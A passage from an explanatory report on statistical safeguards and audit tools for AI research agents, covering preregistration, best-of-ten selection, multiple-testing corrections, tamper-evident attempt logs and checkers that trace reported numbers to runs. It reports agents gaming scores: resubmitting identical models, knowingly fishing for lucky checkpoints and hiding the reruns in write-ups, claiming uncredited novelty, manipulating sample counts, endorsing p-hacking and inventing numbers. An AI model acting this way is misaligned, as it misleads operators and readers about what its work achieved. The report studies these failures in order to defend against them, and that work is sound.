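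When there were several benchmarks to optimize, the top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten problems. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so it could no longer serve as their final test. They instead tested the chosen methods with Petri, which had played no part in the selection. Petri is an automated audit in which one AI model tries to provoke misbehavior in another over several turns of conversation. The chosen methods still beat the untrained model on nearly every problem.

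The safeguards did not stop agents from resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those involved this kind of resubmission. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard. A frozen description does not prevent this, because the method was the same each time. The evaluator would have to refuse duplicates or average their scores.

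The environment also depends on people having chosen good benchmarks and baselines beforehand. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to testing whether agents can invent machine-learning methods. It locks the evaluation code and scores each method in at least three settings. An agent that picks its own research question has no ready-made test of this kind, so it has to write a plan like the one for the image classifier.

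### Objections to preregistration

One complaint is that a plan can commit researchers to a poor question. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, considers this for studies that use AI agents as experimental subjects, and concedes that researchers may have to report an analysis they later recognize as inferior. But a plan can contain branches, such as Vaccaro's example of a rule to use harder test items if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%. Researchers may also depart from the plan as long as they disclose and justify it. A research agent can more simply report the planned result, then write a better plan and run that too. Repeating the work is easy for an agent, so the main extra requirement is another set of fresh data.

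Vaccaro argues that preregistration matters even when experiments are cheap, because cheap experiments make undisclosed searching easier. This is a reply to Horton and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro supports the reply with a simulation that tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have reported almost any result by choosing the right combination. Vaccaro's argument is stronger, because anyone who reruns the published experiment for a dollar will get the same answer without learning about the other 2,429 combinations.

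A more serious problem is that an agent can run a secret pilot and write the plan afterwards. In Vaccaro's template, researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried, and an operator can compare an agent's disclosure with its logs. Better still, the operator can keep the confirmatory data from the agent until it has written its plan. A secret pilot could then use only exploratory data, so it would do no harm.

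Some studies have nothing to hold out, such as those that use a public language model to label public texts. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose preregistering the analysis and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, since nobody can run a pilot on a model that doesn't exist yet.

They tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model classified peer reviews from 2020 as AI-generated or not, and the true share was zero because the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, it compared the calories in people's food logs on two consecutive days, and the later day was lower about half the time. The researchers looked for prompts and settings that produced a false effect on one model, then checked whether the effect carried over to the next model. It did not in 73.9% of cases on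 the first task and 72.7% on the second. In a test they had preregistered, 6 of 7 false effects disappeared on the new model. Testing on a new model is useful but clearly weaker than using fresh data, because about a quarter of the false effects survived, presumably because different models share some biases.

Gunsilius and colleagues object that a complete plan takes away the flexibility that makes agents useful in the first place, and that splitting the data has a similar cost. They would let the agent analyze the full dataset and correct its p-value afterwards. To do so, they reset the agent and rerun it on many random subsamples. They record how often it picks the original analysis on subsamples where that analysis gives a p-value no higher than the original one (*a*<sub>1</sub>), and how often it does so on the others (*a*<sub>0</sub>). If *u* is the original p-value, the corrected value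 is

*u a*<sub>1</sub> / (*u a*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *u*) *a*<sub>0</sub>).

If an agent is equally likely to choose an analysis whether or not the result is favorable (*a*<sub>1</sub> = *a*<sub>0</sub>), its p-value doesn't change. On data from a well-known study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs, GPT-6-Luna picked its original analysis in 12.6% of the favorable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. Correcting for this difference raised its p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. The upper bound, which accounts for the limited number of reruns, was 0.052, just above the 0.05 threshold for significance.

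In the simulated trials with no effects, the correction cut the rate of false findings from 98% to 5%. It also missed more true effects than a fresh test would have. When the program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the correction detected an effect in 49.5% of datasets, while the agent's analysis detected one in 67.9% of new datasets of the same size. Fresh data is therefore the better choice for anyone who can get it, and the correction is mainly for datasets that nobody can extend. The correction also relies on the agent to describe its own analysis truthfully, and it requires many reruns (3,000 for the minimum-wage result alone).

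## Counting the attempts behind a reported improvement

If the agent's files in the running example contain ten runs of the new method, and the reported 72.2 percent was the best of them, the method may have no effect.

### The best of ten runs

If the new method has no effect, its runs vary around the same average as the usual method's, 71.0, with the same standard deviation of 0.8. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best run is

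71.0 + 1.54 × 0.8 = 72.2.

That is the whole reported gain. The table shows what happens with other numbers of runs, again for a method with no effect.

| Runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best accuracy | Chance that the best run reaches 72.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 71.0% | 7% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 71.9% | 29% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 72.2% | 50% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 72.5% | 75% |

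The same arithmetic applies if the agent tried ten useless variants of the method instead of ten seeds. In practice some variants are better than others, so the top score is usually due partly to merit and partly to luck, and nobody can tell from the score alone how much is due to each.

Giving the usual method ten runs as well and comparing best with best removes the bias, but wastes information. The difference between two such maxima has a standard error of 0.66 points, while the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of

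0.8 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.36.

The fix is to train the chosen method on ten fresh seeds and the usual method on ten, then compare the averages. The new average excludes the winning run because the agent picked it for its high score. If the method has no effect, the difference between the averages will fall between −0.7 and 0.7 points in 95% of such experiments. If the true gain is 1.2 points, the difference will usually fall between 0.5 and 1.9. A measured difference of 1.2 would be more than three standard errors above zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 1.95.

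With ten seeds per method, the chance of detecting a true gain is nearly 90% if the gain is 1.2 points, but only a little over a third if it is 0.6 points. This is why the frozen plan in the previous section specified 29 seeds per method.

### InnovationEval: reruns presented as progress

Some agents have knowingly picked lucky runs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. The test measures whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers recently published and that the agent's model has never seen.

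The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a language model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Post-training is the stage after a model's initial training on text. Epoch gave two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each (one GPU-hour is an hour on one AI chip) and no internet access. Each agent had to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline, doing all the work itself from the idea to the analysis.

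Neither agent came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that was within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods the agent had access to. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

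Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. When progress stalled, the agents repeated near-identical training runs, and the transcripts show that both recognized this would falsely inflate their results. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for some metrics, while GPT-5.6 Sol left them out entirely. Owen and Bye call this likely reward hacking, meaning that the agent put the score ahead of the task, but they leave open how much was intentional cheating and how much was confusion.

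Training a model several times and keeping the best copy is sensible for someone who needs one good model, but it is wrong to credit the method with an improvement that came from choosing the best copy.

The write-ups also overstated how new the methods were. They described the mechanisms at length, though these had little effect, and barely acknowledged existing work, even where the agent's reasoning showed that it had built on that work. Few individual statements were false, so a reader checking them one by one could easily miss the problem. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) suggests that new methods are rare in this kind of work. Of 252 agent solutions to AI research tasks, only three still counted as novel after manual review.

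Newer models released before Epoch finished its write-up had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" but did not mention SDPO or credit any source in its account. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. The change it presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the agents also had difficulty implementing a known idea.

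InnovationEval has so far used one target paper and a handful of agents, so it can't show how common this behavior is. By contrast, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports no hidden or misrepresented experiments in two projects, based on a review of the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed. The findings may differ because InnovationEval gave its agents a score to beat, while the two projects posed open questions to which a negative result was an acceptable answer.

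### An acceptance rule for noisy records

If agents compete on a score, the operator can decide in advance how much evidence a record needs. *Prime Intellect's Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes such a rule. The company did 153 agent runs with 18 models on a speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a validation loss (its error on text kept out of training) of 3.28 in as few steps as possible.

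To claim a record, the agent calls a script that trains its recipe eight times, on fixed seeds that the agent cannot change. The script writes a log with the exact source code and all eight losses. A frozen program then accepts the claim if the average loss is below 3.27859, which is 0.00141 below 3.28. This margin reduces the chance of accepting a recipe whose true average is exactly 3.28 from one in two to about one in a thousand.

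In general, for a score that should be low, the threshold is

target − *z* × *σ* / √*n*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation between seeds, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* sets how rarely luck may succeed (3.09 for one in a thousand). Prime Intellect's margin corresponds to a *σ* of about 0.0013. In the running example, where high scores are good, the same rule would require an eight-run average of at least 71.0 + 3.09 × 0.8 / √8 = 71.9 percent, provided that many runs have established the baseline of 71.0.

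Prime Intellect adopted these constraints because agents in earlier runs had manipulated the number of samples to pass the statistical test, or had stopped runs too early. Fixing the number of runs and logging every loss prevents an agent from adding seeds until the average falls below the threshold.

The rule's one-in-a-thousand false acceptance rate applies to each claim, so an agent that submits 100 different recipes, each truly at 3.28, has almost a 10% chance of getting at least one accepted. The rule also uses the same eight seeds every time, so an agent that keeps adjusting its recipe after failed claims may end up fitting them. A final confirmation on seeds the agent has never used would deal with both problems.

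A strict rule also raises the baseline. The public leaderboard had accepted the starting recipe at 3,250 steps, but under Prime Intellect's rule it needed 3,290. Measuring an agent's record under one rule and the baseline under the other would therefore misstate the agent's improvement by 40 steps.

Better agents paid attention to noise without being told to. Prime Intellect gave them a slightly exaggerated estimate of the noise, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured it itself. In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating a recipe on the same seed changes the loss a little, because the chips' calculations are not perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two recipes on a shared seed can reveal a difference that would otherwise take many more runs to detect. This comparison works best when the recipes are similar enough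 for a lucky seed to help both.

Prime Intellect's ranking of the models also has a selection problem. The company launched at least three runs for most models, kept the most promising one after about 24 hours, and ranked the models by their best result. When it chose which runs to keep, two runs of the same model with the same software were about 54 steps apart. The top result, Claude Fable 5's 2,726 steps, is far ahead of the rest, but the ten-step gap between Claude Opus 5 (2,920) and Kimi K3 (2,930) means very little.

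### Many hypotheses and repeated looks

An agent can also search by running many tests. Suppose the training method does nothing, and the agent checks 20 categories of images for an improvement, each with a significance threshold of 0.05. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 64%.

A report that the method "improves the recognition of dogs" would give no hint of the other 19 categories.

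Testing a single hypothesis repeatedly as the data grow also raises the false-positive rate. If an agent checks its results five times, at equal intervals, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, the rate is 14% instead of 5%. It is 19% with ten checks and 25% with twenty, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows without limit.

The bias toward a positive result often comes from the experimenter as well as the agent. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users. In some sessions, the agent went along with an experimenter's wish for a positive result and recommended p-hacking (searching for an analysis that comes out significant), such as dropping data from unfavorable days. The team now audits finished sessions for searches across metrics or time windows,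 exclusions added afterwards, and tests extended after someone saw the results.

### Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg and e-values

Statisticians have corrections for running many tests, and which one to use depends on what kind of error matters. Suppose an agent has run 20 tests. The five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05.

Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. Here 0.001 is below its threshold of 0.0025, but 0.004 is above its threshold of 0.0026, so one finding remains. The method keeps the familywise error rate, which is the probability of making even one false claim, to at most 5% however the tests depend on each other.

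The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the *k*-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × *k*/20, finds the largest *k* that passes, and accepts the findings with the *k* smallest p-values. The fourth p-value passes (0.009 against 0.01) and no later one does, so four findings remain. This method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those accepted. Its usual guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. The method suits a screening stage whose surviving findings the agent will retest. Holm's method is safer for the one claim in an abstract.

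Both methods take a finished list of valid p-values, and neither corrects for checking results repeatedly as data come in. A research agent rarely has a finished list, because it decides what to test next after seeing the last result. E-values suit this situation better. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no effect, so a large value is unlikely to occur by chance.

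An agent can test an improvement with a series of imaginary bets. It starts with $1 and trains the new and the usual method in pairs, each pair on a fresh seed. Before each pair, it bets half its money at even odds that the new method will score higher, so a win multiplies its money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the new method makes no difference, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the agent checks the results. The agent can therefore stop early or add more seeds without invalidating the test. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach $20 (1.5<sup>8</sup> = 25.6). If the true gain is 1.2 points and the runs in a pair vary independently, the agent reaches $20 within 11 pairs about half the time. The test has somewhat less power than a good test of fixed size.

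This protects only one hypothesis. An agent that plays the game once for each of 500 useless methods will almost certainly reach $20 with some of them. In *Evidence-Gated Research*, Guo (2026) simulated a search in which no proposed change was a real improvement and each accepted change became the starting point for the next proposal. Each test accounted for continuous checking, but by the 500th candidate the probability of at least one false acceptance was 0.999.

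A procedure called e-LOND raises the bar as the search goes on. It gives candidate number *t* a share *γ<sub>t</sub>* of the total error budget, with shares that add up to at most 1, and accepts the candidate if its e-value is at least

1 / (0.05 × *γ<sub>t</sub>* × (*R* + 1)),

where *R* is the number of candidates accepted so far. With *γ<sub>t</sub>* = 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)), the first candidate needs an e-value of 40. The tenth needs 2,200 if the procedure has accepted nothing yet, and 1,100 if it has accepted one. This keeps the false discovery rate at 5%, and the agent need not say in advance how many candidates it will try.

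Guarding against false improvements means missing some real ones, and how many depends heavily on the procedure. When Guo gave several procedures identical evidence on 500 candidates, 5% of which were real improvements, e-LOND detected 62% of the real ones and a newer procedure, e-LORD, detected 89%. Both accepted hardly any false ones.

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) tested a version of e-LORD on agents that edit their own prompts and tools. When an agent kept every change that raised its validation score, on average 45.59% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. The statistical test reduced this to 2.78% without hurting final performance. However, the test only checks whether a change makes the agent worse by more than a set tolerance, which is reasonable for maintaining software but too weak to support a claim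 of improvement in a paper.

### How an adaptive search breaks the corrections

If an agent runs 200 tests but reports only 20, any correction for multiple testing will give the wrong significance thresholds. An agent that reports all its tests can still violate the correction's assumptions in other ways.

An agent is more likely to report a false improvement if it uses the same evidence to shape a hypothesis and to test it. In another of Guo's simulations, an agent had 64 variants of a change, none of which was a real improvement. When the agent fixed its choice before seeing the decisive evidence, a useless variant passed in 0.052% of trials. When it used that evidence both to pick the best variant and to test it, one passed in 3.802% of trials, 73 times as often. When it picked the same way but restarted the test with fresh evidence, the rate was 0.063%.

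Another mistake is to treat related observations as independent. Guo simulated data in tightly correlated clusters and found that a useless candidate passed 73% of the time when every row counted as new evidence, but 1.3% of the time when each cluster was combined into one observation. In the running example, a run on 10,000 test images gives 10,000 right-or-wrong answers, all from one model trained with one seed. Those answers give much more evidence about that model than about the training method, so the agent should count seeds rather than images.

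The hardest case is a benchmark that the agent uses throughout its search. Like any held-out data, it becomes less reliable with reuse. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, point out that the usual corrections assume nobody used the test data to design the candidates, so here even a correction based on an accurate count of the tests is too small.

Their procedure, REUSE, tells the agent only which candidate it has accepted, if any, and never the scores. The benchmark can then influence the search only through the sequence of decisions, and the number of possible sequences is finite. If an agent proposes eight candidates per round and has had three accepted in 20 rounds, there are

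C(20, 3) × 8<sup>3</sup> = 1,140 × 512 = 583,680

histories that could have led to this point. REUSE divides its error budget among all of them. This sounds hopelessly strict, but the required gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

In the experiment, a small language model proposed changes to a classifier for 200 rounds, with 2,000 test examples. The researchers then checked each accepted change on separate data. Over 30 repetitions, a rule that always kept the best-scoring candidate accepted about 390 changes, and 75 of them were not real improvements. REUSE accepted about 96, all of them real, and ended with almost the same total gain (7.02 percentage points, compared with 7.04 for the other rule).

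A plain Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the total number of tests, also accepted no false changes, so the experiment does not show that ignoring benchmark reuse did any harm. But Bonferroni accepted very few changes, and the total gain was only 2.35 points. REUSE probably did better because it spends much of its error budget in the first rounds, when large gains are still easy to find. With 10,000 test examples, Bonferroni's gain nearly matched that of REUSE (6.90 against 7.19), so a larger test set may help as much as a more sophisticated correction.

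### The attempt record

All of these methods need to know what the agent tried. For each run, the attempt record should contain:

- a serial number, the start and end times, and which agent or helper agent launched it;
- the exact version of the code and data, the full configuration and the seed;
- the purpose of the run, written before it starts;
- every metric computed, or the reason why the run crashed or somebody stopped it.

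The record should also include the decisions made between runs, such as excluding an outlier, switching the main metric or adding seeds, and what the agent had already seen when it made each one. Vaccaro's list of flexible choices in experiments on AI models is a useful checklist, and includes some that are easy to overlook, such as giving one condition more "thinking room" than another or deciding afterwards how to average across runs. For proofs, the record should list the statements attempted, including any that the agent weakened after failing to prove the original.

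The record should come from software outside the agent's control:

1. A launcher that the agent cannot edit is the only route to the computing hardware. It assigns the serial number and writes the entry before the run starts, so a run that the agent kills still leaves a trace.
2. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. If the agent edits entry 14, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 15.
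3. The launcher regularly sends the latest fingerprint to a place the agent cannot reach. Otherwise an agent with access to the log could rewrite the whole chain from entry 14 onwards.
4. The operator compares the computing time in the record with the time on the hardware's own meter. If an agent used 3,000 GPU-hours and the record explains 2,200, runs are missing.

This makes changes visible but does not prevent them, and it covers runs better than analyses. An agent can calculate 50 metrics from one results file in a few seconds on an ordinary processor, without the launcher recording them. The operator therefore also needs to keep the agent's transcript and commands. In InnovationEval, the transcripts revealed what the reruns were for.

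Without a record of the attempts, a reader can still estimate how unusual a result is. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) have AI agents run many defensible analyses of the same data, then calculate the share that give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They applied this method to a study in which 42 human teams had analyzed the same immigration data. Of the teams' reported analyses, 13.5% gave results as extreme as the most extreme 5% of the agents' results. That is more than one would expect from a neutral choice of analysis, although the agents may have explored a narrower range of analyses than people would. For a single paper, an extreme result is only a reason to ask questions, since a researcher can arrive at an unusual analysis on the first try.

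## Tracing each reported number to the run that produced it

An attempt record lists an agent's runs but doesn't show which of them produced the 72.2 percent in the abstract. Searching the agent's files for "72.2" isn't enough either, because the same digits may appear in several places for different reasons.

### Why finding the number is not enough

Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how badly this search does on papers from the benchmark *Into the Unknown*. They labeled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. The files supported 158 of the results as the papers described them. Of the other 53, 47 were in the files but belonged to another experiment, metric, run or statistic, and six were missing. After the researchers corrected for how they had drawn the sample, misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported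 ones.

Searching the agents' result files for each reported value accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. It also accepted 88% of the numbers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong by changing the last digits. The files contain so many numbers that almost any value appears somewhere in them.

Some of the misattributions were serious. One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its new method, but in the files this was a standard deviation from a different experiment. Another reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its method, but it was the baseline that had reached it. A third gave an overhead factor of 1.57, but that number appeared in the files only as the time a step had taken, in seconds.

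### How the checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether a number belongs to the result it is supposed to describe. The program uses no language model, so it gives the same answer every time and can show which entry it relied on.

1. **Extract the claims.** The program reads the source text of the paper and collects every number with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, and numbers with only one significant digit, which match too many others. It stores each number with its context: the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
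2. **Collect the evidence.** Only result files written by programs count, such as logs and data tables. The paper, the code and the agent's notes don't, because an agent can write a number there without running anything. Each value in a result file becomes an entry with its own context, such as the name under which the program saved it. The program ignores bulk data, for example tables with more than 200 rows.
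3. **Match the values** at the reported precision. An entry of 0.87487 matches a reported 0.8749, and 0.0804 matches 8.04%.
4. **Score the context.** If *C* is the set of words around the claim and *E* the set of words around the entry, the score is

   *s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|).

   The program keeps the highest score among the matching entries.
5. **Compare with decoys.** The program makes ten copies of the claim with slightly different values, which lie 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units of the last digit above and below the real one. For 0.8749, they run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. It scores each decoy in the same way and calculates

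   *p* = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the claim) / (1 + number of decoys).

6. **Give a verdict.** A claim is *certified* if its score is at least 0.12 and *p* is at most 0.1. It is *untraced* if no entry matches its value, and *unattributed* if an entry matches but the link is too weak.

Suppose a claim has eight context words, an entry has five, and they share three. Together they have ten different words, so the score is 3/√(8 × 10) = 0.34. If they share only one word, the score is 1/√(8 × 12) = 0.10, which is too low. With ten decoys, *p* is 1/11 = 0.09 if the real value beats them all. If one decoy does as well as the real value, *p* rises to 2/11 = 0.18, which prevents certification.

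One paper in the sample reported that an entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries match this value. The better match is 0.87487, saved as `half_chain_entropy_bits`, with a score of 0.38. No decoy scores as high, so the program certifies the number. Another paper reported the 0.1000 from the first section as a model's result. Its best match is a configuration setting, and that match scores 0.11, so the program leaves the number unattributed. The human labels agree with both verdicts, though the second score was just below the threshold.

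In the running example, suppose that 72.2 is the best of ten seeds and that the results file lists all ten accuracies under similar names. The decoys for 72.2 are 71.2, 71.4 and so on up to 73.2. The chance that at least one of the other nine seeds matches a decoy is about 86%, and its entry would then score as well as the entry for 72.2. The program would not certify the number, and a person who looked it up would find that it came from a single seed. Catching the problem this way is partly luck, since the program would be just as unlikely to certify a correct number from a dense table of similar results.

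### What a certificate is worth

The researchers fixed the two thresholds before anyone labeled a number. The program certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those were traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). On papers set aside until the program was finished, 27 of 29 certified results were traceable. Two team members labeled the numbers without seeing the program's verdicts. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labeled, although one of them had first revised four labels after a check against the written rules.

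The program certified only about 23% of the results, after correction for sampling. Of the 126 labeled results that it did not certify, 80 were traceable, so treating "not certified" as "false" would be wrong more often than right. The program often missed a correct source because another entry scored higher, or because a sentence contained several numbers and its wording did not fit any of them well.

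The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labeling guide, the context of each number and the program's three best-matching entries. The table compares the three methods on all 211 results.

| Method | Traceable results accepted (of 158) | Unsupported results accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 158 | 50 |
| Checker | 78 | 7 |
| AI verifier | 150 | 19 |

The AI verifier found nearly all the traceable results, but it also accepted 19 unsupported ones, almost three times as many as the checker. All 19 were misattributed. The two methods work well together. Among results not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted were traceable. An operator can let the checker certify what it can, use the AI verifier to sort the rest, and have a person review any results the paper's conclusions depend on.

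In 99 papers from the benchmark, the checker certified on average 76% of the numbers by GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. It certified only 14% for Claude Opus 5.5, although the benchmark's judge had rated that agent's integrity highly. The judge's assessment included only two or three questions per paper about whether numbers could be traced, so the rating may mainly reflect headline numbers, which Claude Opus 5.5 usually got right.

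These differences may partly reflect how clearly each agent names its results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue against this because the checker recognized about half of the labeled traceable results both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents combined. But they chose the sample so that about 40% of it would be certified results, which pushes the recognized share toward the same value for every agent. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about honesty, and better evidence of how much of an agent's paper an operator can check with little effort.

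### Making numbers traceable from the start

Recording which run produced a number is easier than working it out later. Operators should have the launcher described in the previous section write each run's serial number into its results files, save the software versions and hardware details, and keep the raw output of every seed. *Spark-to-Paper* (2026) describes a system that accepts an average as evidence only if it can recalculate it from the underlying runs. This check would catch an agent presenting a single seed's score as an average.

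Saved links do not guarantee that anyone can repeat the work. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026), which describes a way to package whole research sessions, distinguishes inspecting a result from reusing it. Readers can inspect a result by following its links without running anything, but to reuse it, they also need the original inputs and a working software environment.

The agent should then refer to results by name in the paper's source text instead of typing the values. For example, if the results file contains an entry called `new_method.accuracy.mean`, the agent writes that name, and a script replaces it with the value, say 71.0, each time it builds the document. The agent can still choose the wrong entry, but a reader can now see the error without searching the logs, such as when the abstract says "average accuracy" and the source text says `new_method.accuracy.max`. Alfaqeeh and colleagues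 expect inserting values this way to remove most of the misattribution they found, though they have not tested it.

*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that lets readers click from each number in the finished paper to a note with its formula. The note links to a table, the table to an output file, and the output file to the lines of code that wrote it.

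Links can also go out of date, for instance when an agent repeats a run after writing the paragraph that cites it. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a ledger that shows which statements still depend on a replaced result. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes an append-only log, so that earlier versions of a claim stay visible after the agent revises it.

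Without such records, an auditor often can't reach any verdict. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their own research system with three others on three tasks, checking whether each claim matched its cited sources, the code or the experiments. For the other systems, 14 of 344 checks found a definite mismatch, and 172 could not be decided because records were missing. Their own system requires the agent to produce specified records at every stage. Of its 362 checks, 3 found a definite mismatch and 26 could not be decided. The researchers were auditing their own work, and the systems made different claims. Nearly all of the difference was in how many claims an auditor could check, so the results are weak evidence of which system makes fewer false claims.

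### Blocking a number until its evidence exists

Some systems print only numbers that they have on record. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) stores every value its experiments produce in a registry that the writing agent can read but not change. A program builds the tables from the registry. After the agent writes the text, another program compares each number with the registry entries for the same experimental condition. If a number in the abstract or the results has no match, the program rejects the draft.

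Liu and colleagues switched off the registry to see what it was preventing. An AI judge then accepted five of ten papers instead of three, but three of those five contained values that appeared in no measurement record. The sample is small, but it is worrying that the judge favored the papers with invented numbers.

The tolerance for matching a number to its record also matters. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system that blanks out table cells whose value is not within 1% of a measured one. In the running example, this system would accept a reported 72.2 if the measured value were 71.5, although the difference is more than half of the claimed gain. The checker of Alfaqeeh and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring a match at the reported precision.

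*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) has the writing agent tag each number with the log line it came from. A program found a matching value on the tagged line for 627 of 639 numbers, and most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU". However, the program accepted differences of up to 5%, so a tag on 72.2 could point to the usual method's result of 71.0 and still pass.

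Meng and colleagues also examined papers by other systems and found a clear misattribution in one by AI Scientist-v2, a research agent from Sakana AI. The paper reported a score of 25.39, but the agent's submitted solution scored 22.79. The higher score came from an ablation, an experiment in which the agent had changed one component to see its effect. The model that wrote the paper had received summaries from every stage of the project and picked a more favorable number. The same mixing of stages explained four of the seven wrong scores the researchers found for this system, although one of the four was too low. An operator could reduce the risk by giving the writing model the final run's results separately from everything else.

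An agent also needs something to write when a value doesn't exist. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) gave two older models small invented datasets and asked for results sections that included quantities missing from the data, such as a p-value or the computing time. GPT-4o-mini made up numbers for all the missing quantities, and GPT-5.2 did so for 73% of them. When the instructions told the models to leave a marked gap instead, the rates fell to 27% for GPT-4o-mini and zero for GPT-5.2.

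But models can disobey instructions under pressure. In a similar test with citations, Jha and colleagues told the models that the editor would not accept gaps. GPT-4o-mini then filled 72% of the gaps with citations that the rules forbade, and GPT-5.2 filled 8%. A program that blocks the paper from being built is harder to override with this kind of pressure.

### EviBound's two gates

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system with two gates. Before a task starts, the agent must write a contract that names the run, the files it will produce and the metrics it will record. The first gate rejects contracts that are incomplete or contain placeholders. After the run, the second gate queries MLflow, a program for logging experiments, to check that the run exists, that it finished and that it produced the files named in the contract. If the contract gives an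 allowed range for a metric, the gate checks that too. The result can enter the report only after passing these checks.

Chen tried the system on eight short machine-learning tasks with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without gates, the agent reported success on all eight, and none of the successes could be verified. With both gates, seven were verified, and the first gate blocked the eighth because its contract contained placeholder values. The gates added about 8% to the running time.

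The experiment's design weakens this contrast. Logging was optional for the agent without gates, so some of its tasks may have succeeded without leaving the record that the test of success required. That test was also nearly the same as the second gate, so it is unsurprising that everything the gate let through passed the test. The experiment covered only one model and eight tasks, each done once.

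When only the second gate was active, it blocked the claims from both tasks that failed verification, though Chen cites these failures as evidence that both gates are necessary. In one of the tasks, the agent had promised eight metrics, but its code recorded only five. The first gate would have revealed this before the run, so its main benefit here would have been to save computing time.

Neither gate compares the numbers in the report with those in the log, so a report could cite a finished run with all its files in place and still give an accuracy from a different run. Gates like these help catch claims of work that never happened, but an operator needs the checker or values inserted by a script to guard against numbers attributed to the wrong run.

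### Checking the code behind the number

A paper can report a number from the right run but misdescribe what that run did. For example, an agent may plan to add a component to an existing model, replace the model instead, and report the score as if the addition had worked. Meng and colleagues found that the method section matched the code in only 3 of 15 papers by AutoResearchClaw, even though the system has a registry. The agent that wrote those papers could see descriptions of the experiments but not the code.

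Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, built an auditing system called ReAgent that checks the code and then runs it:

1. It turns each claim in the paper into a structured record with the method, dataset, metric, settings and reported result.
2. It searches the code for the parts that implement the claim, and notes anything missing or different.
3. It works out which program to run and what output to expect.
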